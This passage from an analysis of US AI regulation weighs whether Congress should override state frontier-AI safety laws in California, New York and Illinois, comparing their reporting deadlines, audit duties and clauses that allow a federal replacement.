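None of these proposals is known to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Its supporters will then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers as a result of the November elections.

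### Whether Congress should override state laws

The federal government has already tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order that PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) described as an effort to "wrest control" of AI regulation from the states. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state statute. Days later, according to the National Law Review, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act.

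Supporters of a single federal law complain that state laws form a patchwork. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) uses that word for the growing number of state rules, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's law as another unique standard. Each state has its own forms, fees and deadlines, and New York's office can add reporting requirements later. Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* reports that Anthropic supported SB 53 early but would prefer a consistent federal approach. A federal evaluator could also use classified knowledge that a state disaster agency will not have.

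The complaint is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points to a common regulatory model in the three states, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. A developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline can send the same facts to California well before California's deadline. The main additional burden is the Illinois audit, which a company with over $500 million in revenue can afford. The case for federal rules would be much stronger if twenty states each required a different audit.

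States can also act when Congress does not. California passed its law eight months after the federal reporting duty ended, and Congress had not replaced that duty by December 2026. If a federal statute replaced the state laws with only voluntary testing, American developers would lose their main legal duties to publish safety results and report serious incidents. Companies that found the state rules inconvenient would then have less reason to support a stronger federal law.

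The state laws already allow for a federal replacement. California and New York may accept a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own. Illinois also requires the federal rule to mandate independent audits of risk assessments and incident reporting. These provisions would spare companies duplicate work without lowering the standard. Congress could still override the state laws without meeting these conditions, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Most Democrats thought the limits on state law in the Obernolte–Trahan draft were too broad, so a similar bill will probably need either narrower limits or much stronger federal duties to pass the next Congress.
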